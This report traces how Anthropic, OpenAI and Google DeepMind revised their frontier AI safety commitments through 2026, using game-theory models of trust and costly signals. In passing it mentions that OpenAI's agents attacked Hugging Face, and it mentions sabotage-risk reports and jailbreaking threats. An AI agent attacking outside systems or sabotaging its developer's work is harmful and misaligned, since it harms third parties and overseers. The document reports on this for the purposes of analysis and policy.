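In a footnote to its 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous, because that reasoning leads to a "race to the bottom". It allowed an exception only for an "extreme emergency", which would not have included an ordinary competitor releasing a better product. For example, if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to prevent it, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions substantially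 after consulting governments and making its reasons as public as possible.

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic widened this escape clause in October 2024. Under the new wording, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept, Anthropic could lower its own requirements if another frontier developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. The clause no longer required a rogue state or an imminent catastrophe. The rationale was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge how high that risk was and press the US government to regulate.

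The new clause, also in a footnote, reversed the 2023 footnote, since a rival's dangerous model could now be a reason for Anthropic to accept more danger from its own. On its first page, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. The promise to pause had therefore been conditional for 16 months before Anthropic dropped it, although many people thought it was binding.

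Anthropic made two smaller changes in 2025. In March it dropped a promise to work out the danger tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. It said that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its protections. In May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against "sophisticated insiders", meaning people with access to the systems that process a model's weights. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this level was large numbers of users jailbreaking a model, or tricking it into ignoring its restrictions, rather than theft by one of a few employees. That is plausible, but the standard stopped covering the people best placed to steal a model in the same month that it first took effect.

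### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which contains no promise to pause. Anthropic also moved the most demanding protections, including security strong enough to keep government hackers from stealing a model, from its own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it could lower if rivals were careless, but now starts from a lower one that it promises to raise only if rivals do the same or Anthropic has a clear lead.

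No working protection was weakened in the process. Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, and it promises to keep them or replace them with protections at least as strong, whatever other companies do. The ASL-3 protections include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen questions and answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic also pays people who find jailbreaks, makes exceptions to the filters only for trusted users, and has extra controls against theft of its model weights.

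The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover released models and the more dangerous models that only its staff use, and they must explain why the benefits justify the risk. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals' models being dangerous anyway, the report needs approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission. An independent review is compulsory only if a model is powerful enough to transform AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. Williams and Freund complain that until both conditions are met, Anthropic will largely be assessing its own work.

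Anthropic has since both tightened and loosened these rules. In April 2026 it gave the Trust the power to demand an outside review and to approve the reviewers. In July it stopped requiring that everyone with ordinary clearance see the full report, and now requires that at least 200 employees see it.

Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding goals. By April, Anthropic had met two of them by starting some ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on its data retention policies. Starting a research project is much easier than making it succeed, so meeting these goals is weak evidence that the Roadmap will push the company to do difficult things.

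### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic had planned to strengthen its protections whenever a model crossed a danger threshold, and hoped the test results would persuade governments and other developers to act. When it announced its new policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but a model that passes may still be of little use to somebody trying to make a weapon. Laboratory studies with real people would be better evidence, but they take so long that more powerful models are available before the studies finish.

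Anthropic also blamed politics, saying that governments had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety. Its last reason was that no company could provide the highest levels of protection alone. The think tank RAND has described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible", and expects that achieving it would require help from national security agencies.

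In the policy, Anthropic gives more weight to competition from rivals. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Futurism reports. The company's stated reason is unusually direct evidence that competition caused a rollback. Even the problem of impossible security standards depends on competition, since a company without rivals could wait until the standards could be met. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, and it gave up the promise because it expected to face pressure to break it later.

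Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues that a unilateral promise to pause was never a good idea. He had been pushing for a new policy since February 2025. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would need protection against state hackers within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to provide it in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much. Staff therefore had a strong incentive to conclude that a model was still below the threshold for needing that protection. He thinks the company can describe dangers more honestly if admitting them doesn't automatically stop its work.

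Karnofsky also judges a promise by the work that results from it. He credits the old policy with getting teams across Anthropic to cooperate on resistance to jailbreaks, a difficult but achievable goal that he believes they would otherwise have neglected. In his view, an unachievable goal distorts a company's priorities without making it much safer, and burdensome measures with small benefits make people less willing to accept useful ones.

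Karnofsky also does not think a unilateral pause by Anthropic would help at present. He expects that Anthropic would look alarmist, its competitors would find it easier to recruit staff and raise money, and governments would still do nothing. Some companies not far behind would welcome the opportunity. He also thinks a company is more credible proposing a general slowdown when it is in the lead. He accepts that a unilateral pause might be right in other circumstances, but doubts that anyone can specify them in advance. He does not believe any frontier developer would have slowed down much because of a policy like this one, and he considers it more honest to say so.

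Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to its president, so he has a large stake in its success, but his arguments can be judged on their merits. His argument about incentives is good, though it applies to any rule with serious consequences, including the laws that Anthropic says it wants, because a company facing a legal limit would also have reason to underrate its models. It supports having someone outside the company measure the models as much as it supports dropping the rule.

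The claim that a lab pausing alone would achieve nothing, or even make the world less safe, is more doubtful. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone still makes catastrophe less likely. The model leaves out the safety research and political influence that Anthropic fears losing, so the disagreement depends on how much those are worth, which nobody has measured.

Anthropic could also have kept its promise and waited to see whether it ever needed the escape clause. Karnofsky does not think this would have been obviously wrong, but he believed the old policy was already doing damage. Williams and Freund point out that a company relying on the clause would be tempted to understate the risk it was adding. The same temptation exists under version 3.0, because a company can still use a Risk Report to justify a dangerous model by pointing to rivals' models.

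### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic replaced the pause with three promises about competitors, set out in an appendix to version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

Anthropic promises that if it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic would use its lead to take precautions, as the leader does in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

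Anthropic has promised to match or exceed its competitors' precautions, and to delay its own models until it does, but only if every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong argument that the model is safe.

The remaining promise covers the case where a single competitor has found a much better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything. Of the three promises, only this one already applies to today's models.

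None of the promises requires a delay in the situation that Anthropic considers likely, a close race in which at least one company takes few precautions. They may not secure restraint even among careful companies. If two developers each promised to match the other's strong safeguards, they would have to keep any that both already had, but neither would have to adopt them first. The companies would also need to know a good deal about each other. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and Karnofsky describes the appendix as a signal of intentions that does not solve the coordination problem. Since April 2026 the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause in other cases, as it always could.

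OpenAI added its own condition about rivals to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. OpenAI wrote in a summary of the changes that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this line, though the framework's full text is stricter than Anthropic's escape clause was at the time.

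| Policy | When the company may lower its safeguards | Limits on how far | What it must make public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | In an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state | None stated | Its reasons, as far as possible |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | When a rival has passed, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | None stated | The overall level of risk, including from its own models |
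| OpenAI, from April 2025 | When it has rigorously confirmed that a rival has developed or released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Must stay more protective than the rival and not meaningfully increase the overall risk | The change, and information to show that it is still more protective |

If every developer adopted OpenAI's rule, they could not undercut one another's safeguards, because each would have to stay safer than the company it was responding to. But one developer without such a rule can still lead the others to weaken their safeguards, and OpenAI's limits are weakest when that rival is most reckless. If the rival has no safeguards, almost any safeguard is more protective. The requirement not to increase overall risk also becomes easier to meet, because once a dangerous model is public, the next one adds less harm.

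It would also be hard to tell whether OpenAI had lowered its safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new text, praised the framework's clearer structure and its attention to models that misbehave inside the company. But the commentary objected that OpenAI generally does not specify how certain it must be that its safeguards work, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

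Google DeepMind's condition is broader than either. In February 2025 its Frontier Safety Framework began to describe its protections as recommendations for the industry as a whole, and said that Google's adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The condition can apply whenever others fail to take the same precautions, even if no rival does anything dangerous.

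Google revised its AI principles in the same month, dropping a 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It had made the promise after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. Demis Hassabis and another senior executive, James Manyika, explained the new principles by citing a global competition for AI leadership, which they said democracies should win. The old promise had restricted what Google could sell since 2018, so dropping it had a more immediate effect than dropping a promise about a future pause.

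### Moving the danger line

A company can also loosen a promise by changing the ability that triggers it. Until February 2026, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to do all the work of a junior remote researcher. For a model that reached it, Anthropic had promised ASL-3 security and a written case that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals to an acceptable level. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold, but that ruling out that a model had done so was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic abolished the threshold two weeks later.

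Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set a single, higher threshold for automated research, which a model would cross if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By version 3.4, the threshold would be crossed if either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress had reached twice its previous pace, plausibly because of automation.

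Suppose progress would have slowed by half without AI tools, but the tools double it, so the overall pace stays the same. The models would not meet the test for acceleration. Anthropic considered cases like this and decided they should not count, because it wants the threshold to mark the start of a runaway process in which AI improves itself faster and faster.

Anthropic had been working on the rewrite for about a year, though its timing in February looks suspicious, and it still published a report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage. It has also added a category for AI systems that could sabotage the work of the company using them. However, a model's ability to do a junior researcher's job no longer obliges Anthropic to argue that the risk is acceptable.

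Some redefinitions are not clearly looser or stricter. Version 3.0 included a threshold for models that could significantly help an expert team make new chemical or biological weapons with the potential to do far more damage than COVID-19. In May 2026 Anthropic lowered the damage required to roughly that of COVID-19 but raised the ability required. The model must now be able to stand in for one of the world's few leading specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit.

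Both Anthropic and OpenAI have given nuclear weapons a smaller place in their policies. Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological risks from version 3.0 of its policy without explaining why, as Williams and Freund note. In 2025 OpenAI moved these risks from the categories in which a dangerous result triggers safeguards to those it mainly studies. It explained that much of the knowledge needed to build a bomb is classified, and that a bomb-maker also needs fissile material and specialised equipment. In effect, OpenAI is relying on controls that governments built up during the nuclear arms race. Its models still refuse requests for help with such weapons.

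OpenAI's removal of persuasion from the framework was more disputed. Fortune reported the concern that testing models for their ability to spread disinformation had gone from mandatory to voluntary. This comes closer than most of the other cases to removing a working protection. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and said it would instead prohibit political manipulation and watch for organised influence campaigns. Those measures can catch misuse after release, but a test beforehand could have delayed the release. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the abilities it tests for, so competition did not force both companies to drop the subject.

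### What governments repealed and what they added

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest AI models to inform the government about their training plans and the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Officials had drafted a rule to make the reports routine but had not finished it, so the repeal ended a safeguard that was only partly in operation.

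The order had applied to every American developer, so repealing it did not help any of them catch up with the others. The administration's argument was about foreign competition. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The June 2026 executive order restored some federal oversight but made it voluntary for companies.

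Other governments have tightened their rules. California, New York and the European Union now expect frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic counts this as a success of its original policy, which helped to establish the practice. California also requires companies to follow their published frameworks and justify any major change. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice agree to go ahead with a model only if they themselves judge its large-scale risks acceptable. This is close to the promise Anthropic dropped.

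Companies have responded by separating their legal duties from their voluntary promises. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. In May 2026 OpenAI published an equivalent, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), but said its Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. A company can therefore loosen its voluntary policy without changing its legal duties, and readers need to check both to know what it must do.

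### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also press a company to loosen its safeguards as its customer. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. It later demanded the right to use the company's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on keeping two restrictions, against mass surveillance of Americans and against fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a supply chain risk, a designation intended for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said ruled out the same uses.

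Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the department's action, finding that it was probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism.

Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause only three days before Hegseth's announcement. The dispute probably did not cause that change, since Karnofsky had been working on the new policy for a year and the policy does not cover the restrictions the Pentagon objected to. The two decisions are a reason not to describe a company as simply loosening or tightening its safeguards, since Anthropic gave up a promise that had not yet required it to pause but kept other restrictions even though it lost a large customer over them. The pressure from the Pentagon also differed from the pressure described in Anthropic's new policy, because the company would have lost the contract for refusing even if no rival had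 been ahead of it. However, a rival that was ready to step in made it easier for the department to punish the refusal.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from a model

The Chinese developer Moonshot provides one of the clearest examples of tightening. When it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model scored 33 percent, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement.

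This method suits a company that publishes its weights, as Moonshot did on 4 November. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computers can leave out any separate filter. It is harder to add skills that the model never learned, though a determined user could train it on the missing material. Moonshot knowingly accepted a lower score even though developers compete on scores, which is evidence that competition does not always weaken safeguards. It may have given up little, however, because most customers do not buy a model to break into other people's computers.

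## How a loosened safeguard changes what others believe

Critics of these rollbacks often argue that the harm goes beyond the lost safeguard. They say that people who see a company loosen a safeguard take it as a sign of what the company is like and trust it less, and that rival developers then hold back less themselves, so a single rollback can spread through the industry. Any of these steps might fail. Observers may not notice the rollback, or they may have expected it all along. A rival may also trust the company less but carry on as before, because its own restraint never depended on trust.

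### When a rival's restraint depends on trust

A simple game shows when trust matters. Two developers each choose whether to keep a safeguard that slows them down or loosen it. The table gives one developer's payoffs.

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival loosens |
|---|---|---|
| Developer restrains itself | 3 | 0 |
| Developer loosens | 2 | 1 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if none of them runs off after a hare. Each developer wants to restrain itself as long as the other does. Let p be a developer's trust in its rival, meaning the probability it assigns to the rival holding back. Restraint earns 3p on average, and loosening earns 2p + (1 − p) = p + 1. Restraint is therefore at least as good as loosening if 3p ≥ p + 1, which is true when trust is at least 1/2.

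If the 2 is changed to a 4, a developer gains more by loosening alone than from mutual restraint. Loosening then earns 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1, which is more than 3p for any p. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Both developers loosen and get 1 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 3 each. Trust no longer matters, since a developer that is certain of its rival's restraint still does better by loosening. It can matter again if the two meet repeatedly, because a developer may hold back in one round to keep its rival's cooperation in the next.

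Restraint requires more trust when the reward for being first is larger. If loosening alone is worth 2.5 instead of 2, trust must be at least 2/3, and if it is worth 2.9, trust must be at least about 0.91. Restraint requires less trust when being left behind is less harmful. If a developer that restrains itself alone gets 0.5 instead of 0, trust of 1/3 is enough.

It is hard to tell from companies' statements whether they are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all said that they could support slowing or pausing AI development. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety, points out that each offer depends on several well-funded companies in several countries stopping at the same time, on terms that everyone can verify. No company offered to slow or pause first.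 A developer would make the same conditional offer if it were in an assurance game and distrusted its rivals, or if it were in a prisoner's dilemma and wanted to look responsible.

If Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky is right that some companies close behind would welcome a rival's pause, their payoff is the 4, not the 2. Anthropic's promise then never restrained them, and withdrawing it cannot have made them less careful. But the payoffs may differ from one safeguard to another. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons loses a company few customers, so developers might keep it as long as others do, even if none would pause training if others did too.

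### What observers can see

Most rollbacks are harder to notice than Anthropic's dropped promise to pause, which made headlines. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven of those developers. For each important change, Zhu checked whether a reader of only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. In 64 percent of cases, the reader would not. The company mentioned the general subject in about half of those cases and did not mention the change at all in the rest, which made up 30 percent of all important changes.

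Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document or a list of recommendations. Companies failed to identify 70 percent of these changes, compared with 52 percent of the changes that strengthened a commitment. For example, Google DeepMind once defined a danger threshold for AI research partly as double the pace of progress in 2020 to 2024. It replaced this with an acceleration from "historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access. The new version left this to the company's discretion, and OpenAI did not include the change among the twelve items in its changelog.

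Anthropic usually publishes a marked-up copy showing every edit to its policy, but it did not publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision. Zhu found 86 important changes in that version. Anthropic clearly identified 28 of them in its account of the revision, mentioned the general subject of another 31 and left out 27. xAI has published no account of any of its revisions.

Language models did much of the coding for the study, and no second person independently checked it. The models often disagreed about whether a company had disclosed a change fully or only in part, so the 30 percent figure is more reliable than the 64 percent. Zhu draws no conclusion about motives, since the people who write changelogs may just be more interested in what they have added. The old and new texts are mostly public, so a rival's policy staff can compare two versions in an afternoon, but hardly any customers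 will. Unannounced changes are therefore more likely to leave the public with too much trust than to fool competitors.

It is harder still to find out whether a company does what its framework requires. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the same twelve companies' frameworks and found the wording so vague that outsiders often could not determine whether a company had kept a commitment. The median score was about 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practices already in use among the twelve would have scored 54 percent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that few outsiders have assessed whether developers comply with their frameworks, partly because no standard audit exists.

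The most detailed compliance study covers an older set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024 on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke these down into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13 percent. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was only 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero.

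These scores show that an outsider could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised. The companies may have kept more of their promises than that, because Wang and colleagues gave no credit for anything done without published evidence, and a company has good reason to keep quiet about how it guards its weights. Outsiders therefore have to judge a company mostly by its general reputation, and a rollback that becomes public may influence their opinion more than it should.

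### What a rollback reveals

A trustworthy developer is one that will hold back when it next faces a choice like the one in the assurance game. Suppose an observer's trust in a developer, meaning the probability they assign to its being trustworthy, is 0.6. The developer then loosens a safeguard. Say trustworthy developers do this with probability 0.3, perhaps because the safeguard turned out to be useless, and other developers do it with probability 0.8.

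Out of 100 developers like this one, 60 would be trustworthy, and 18 of those would loosen the safeguard. Of the other 40, 32 would loosen it. So 50 would loosen it in total, and only 18 of them would be trustworthy. When the observer learns that this developer has loosened the safeguard, trust falls from 0.6 to 18/50, or 0.36. A rival that restrains itself only if trust is at least 1/2 would then stop restraining itself.

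The result changes if competition is so intense that trustworthy developers also loosen safeguards most of the time. If they do so with probability 0.7, 42 of the 60 trustworthy developers loosen, along with 32 of the 40 untrustworthy ones. Trust falls only to 42/74, or 0.57, so the rival still holds back. The same rollback can therefore end cooperation or leave it intact, depending on how the observer explains it. Every developer that loosens a safeguard has a reason to blame competition, as Anthropic did. Because an untrustworthy developer would make the same excuse, the observer has to judge the competitive pressure from other evidence.

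An observer who accepts the excuse should think better of the developer's intentions but expect less restraint from it while the race lasts, because even a trustworthy developer will probably loosen the next safeguard too if the pressure continues. With these numbers, the developer has about a 26 percent chance of keeping the next safeguard if strong pressure explains the rollback and persists, compared with 38 percent if there was no such pressure.

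Keeping a safeguard is also evidence of trustworthiness. If trustworthy developers loosen only 30 percent of the time, 42 of the 60 keep the safeguard, compared with only 8 of the other 40. An observer who knows that a developer kept it should raise trust from 0.6 to 0.84. But if observers miss 70 percent of loosenings, which was Zhu's figure for weakened commitments, a developer that seems to have kept its safeguard may have loosened it unnoticed, and trust rises only to 0.64. When some companies revise their promises quietly, those that keep theirs therefore lose most of the trust they would have gained.

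All these probabilities are invented, and real observers do not calculate like this. The arithmetic is useful mainly because it separates two questions that people often confuse when they argue about a rollback: how surprising it would be for a trustworthy company to act this way, and how much the observer trusted the company beforehand.

### Promises that are expensive to fake

Anyone can promise to be careful, so observers learn more from actions that a careless company would find too expensive to imitate. Political scientists call these costly signals. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways leaders can make their intentions believable to other states. They can tie their hands by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for abandoning. They can also sink costs by spending money up front, for instance to mobilise troops.

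Anthropic's promise to pause was an attempt to bind its own future decisions. No law enforced it, so the only penalty for breaking it was other people's anger. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point against Karnofsky, who has complained that people treated the policy as a set of hard commitments. If critics had agreed in advance not to be angry, the promise would have had no force.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek added two types of signal: those whose costs the sender pays in instalments and those whose costs it can later reduce. In Quek's experiments, all four types could make a message more believable when the costs were high, but only signals with reducible costs did so when the costs were low.

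Fearon was writing mainly about threats, and reassuring a rival is harder than threatening one, because an untrustworthy developer also wants to reassure its rivals and may want to more than a trustworthy one does. Suppose that both developers will loosen their safeguards, and get 1 each, unless one of them makes a gesture that persuades the other to restrain itself. A trustworthy developer that makes the gesture restrains itself as well and gets 3, a gain of 2. An untrustworthy developer, with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, loosens anyway and gets 4, a gain of 3. The untrustworthy developer would give up more to make the gesture, so a large sacrifice does not prove good intentions.

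A reassuring gesture has to hurt a cheat more than an honest developer. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) found that states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. For an AI company, giving outside evaluators free access might qualify, because it would do little harm to a company that follows its own rules but would expose one that planned to break them. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model on people in a laboratory, and in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* they report strong support for its predictions about which way signals change behaviour. Their experiments did not involve AI, so they support the logic without showing how strongly a company would respond.

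By this standard, much of the recent restraint by AI companies is only moderately reassuring. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI introduced monitoring that adds about 20 percent in computing overhead after its agents attacked Hugging Face. PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold in August, after its two-week pause in reinforcement learning. These measures were expensive, but a company that only wanted to calm regulators after an embarrassing accident might have taken them too. The monitoring is the better signal, since OpenAI has to keep paying for it after public attention fades.

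Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model has a similar weakness. The company has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to security, safety and compliance, and is transferring more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). But Anthropic's share price rose on the day of the announcement. If investors reward a delay, a company that doesn't care about safety may announce one too.

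### The reaction to Anthropic's version 3.0

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, making it harder for anyone to trust the company and for developers and governments to cooperate. He credits Anthropic for admitting this in advance instead of waiting until it would have had to pause. But he now treats its policies as statements of intent, and he objects when employees still call them commitments. He has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever takes a long pause that seriously hurts the company.

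People had reasons to believe the promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When a critic wrote that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read it. Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy stated the conditions clearly, and that he never said they would not change. Habryka set up a prediction market where people could bet on whether the company's commitments would ever force it to pause, and by April 2026 it put the chance near zero.

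For some observers, this was the second disappointment. Ruben Bloom recalls Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic later advanced it, and its scaling policy became the new reason to trust the company. In the example above, one rollback lowers trust from 0.6 to 0.36, and a second of the same kind lowers it to 0.17.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, had almost no trust to lose. He wrote that if he had ever believed in the policy, he would probably feel betrayed. An observer who starts with trust of 0.05 would lower it only to 0.02 after the same rollback. The loudest critics of a broken promise may be the people whose opinion it changed least, so the number of angry posts is a poor measure of lost trust.

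The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the promise to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more willing to consider strict laws. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, partly agreed. He wrote that the company and many of its staff had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, that this showed poor judgement, and that he was among those who had acted poorly. He accepted that the policy had played some role in recruiting, but doubted that it had made regulation less likely.

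Thomas also said that many staff could follow early discussion of a policy like version 3.0 from January 2025, more than a year before its release. Employees who did so had time to adjust and learned little from the announcement, while outsiders received all the bad news at once.

### Whether an honest retreat deserves less blame

Anthropic's defenders reply that a weaker promise the company will keep is better than a stronger one it would have broken. Williams and Freund acknowledge that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments, and that the company had failed to correct the impression that its promise was binding. But they think openly dropping the promise and explaining why was better than either pausing and falling behind or keeping the promise and relying on the escape clause later. They also worried less than other critics because they had never thought a pause likely.

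This is a good defence of what Anthropic did in February 2026, but it does not answer the complaint that in 2023 the company made a promise it would later find unworkable and benefited from people believing it. Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the policy but should never have published it, and that people should still hold the company accountable for breaking its word. Without some penalty, any company could gain trust with an impressive promise and honestly withdraw it just before it became hard to keep.

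Too large a penalty for breaking safety promises causes a different problem: if a company is punished more for breaking a promise than for never making one, its safest course is to promise nothing. A reader of Mowshowitz's post, who no longer took Anthropic's statements at face value, was still distressed that critics punished Anthropic more for breaking safety promises than they punished OpenAI for caring less about safety.

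Sam Bowman, also of Anthropic, wrote that the company had misjudged how favourable the political situation would be. He added that the new policy still has force because outsiders can check more of its claims about risks. Williams and Freund think that Anthropic can rebuild trust only by following through on the new policy. That may take years, because the requirements that would burden the company most will apply only to models more powerful than today's.

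Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on military use in the same week as version 3.0, which makes it harder to judge what the loosened safeguard shows about the company. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for the refusal and concludes that observers should expect more from a company that takes a stand now than from one that says it will take a stand later. This fits the idea of costly signals, because by then Anthropic had already lost a Pentagon contract over its refusal but had not yet given up anything for its promise to pause.

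### How much trust Anthropic lost

The Future of Life Institute's index gives a rough idea of expert opinion, though Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risks from AI and that several reviewers share its concerns. One of the index's seven reviewers judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the index includes a recommendation that the company restore the credibility of its commitments. Yet Anthropic came first in July 2026 with a C+, the same grade as the previous winter, and its framework got the highest grade. The grades measure a company's practices and policies, so a reviewer could rate Anthropic above its rivals without believing its next promise.

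Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November 2026 in the largest stock market flotation in history, according to UA.News. This suggests that breaking a safety promise had no serious financial penalty, which is a reason to give less weight to the next promise that relies on public anger to enforce it. The sale is not evidence that investors trusted Anthropic's safety promises, because they were mainly buying a share of its future profits.

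Very few people will have read a scaling policy, and general surveys about trust in AI or technology companies cannot isolate the effect of a rollback. Trust might fall because people fear for their jobs, or because they heard about the attack on Hugging Face. To measure the effect of a rollback, researchers could survey similar people before and after it, or describe it to a random half of respondents and compare the two halves' answers. They would also have to ask whether respondents expect the company to keep its promises when a rival is ahead, because people who happily use a chatbot every day may still doubt that.

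### Whether other developers followed

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Some writers treat such imitation as an established fact. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) states that when one lab weakens its standards, the others have market incentives to follow, but those incentives are not evidence that any lab has done so.

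The best-known changes came long before Anthropic's version 3.0, so that rewrite does not seem to have prompted them. Google DeepMind and OpenAI added their conditions about rivals in the first half of 2025, after Anthropic had widened its own escape clause. They may have copied that clause, or all three companies may have been responding to the same competition.

Zhu's counts allow a rough test. Excluding Anthropic's own revisions, about 75 percent of the changes companies made to existing commitments before 2026 weakened them, compared with about 60 percent in 2026. Google DeepMind's and Meta's 2026 revisions strengthened commitments more often than they weakened them, while xAI's revision that June mostly weakened them. These figures show no general rush to loosen commitments. But they cover only a few companies, some of the 2026 revisions may have come before version 3.0, and a small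 change in wording counts the same as dropping a promise to pause. The other companies might also have strengthened their commitments more without Anthropic's example.

OpenAI's conduct later in the year is further evidence against a simple chain reaction. On 18 August it announced that it had slowed development. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and to early signs that a coming model, Astra, might cross OpenAI's most serious threshold for cyberattacks. Neither reason concerns OpenAI's trust in Anthropic. OpenAI's own accident seems to have affected its behaviour more than Anthropic's broken promise did.

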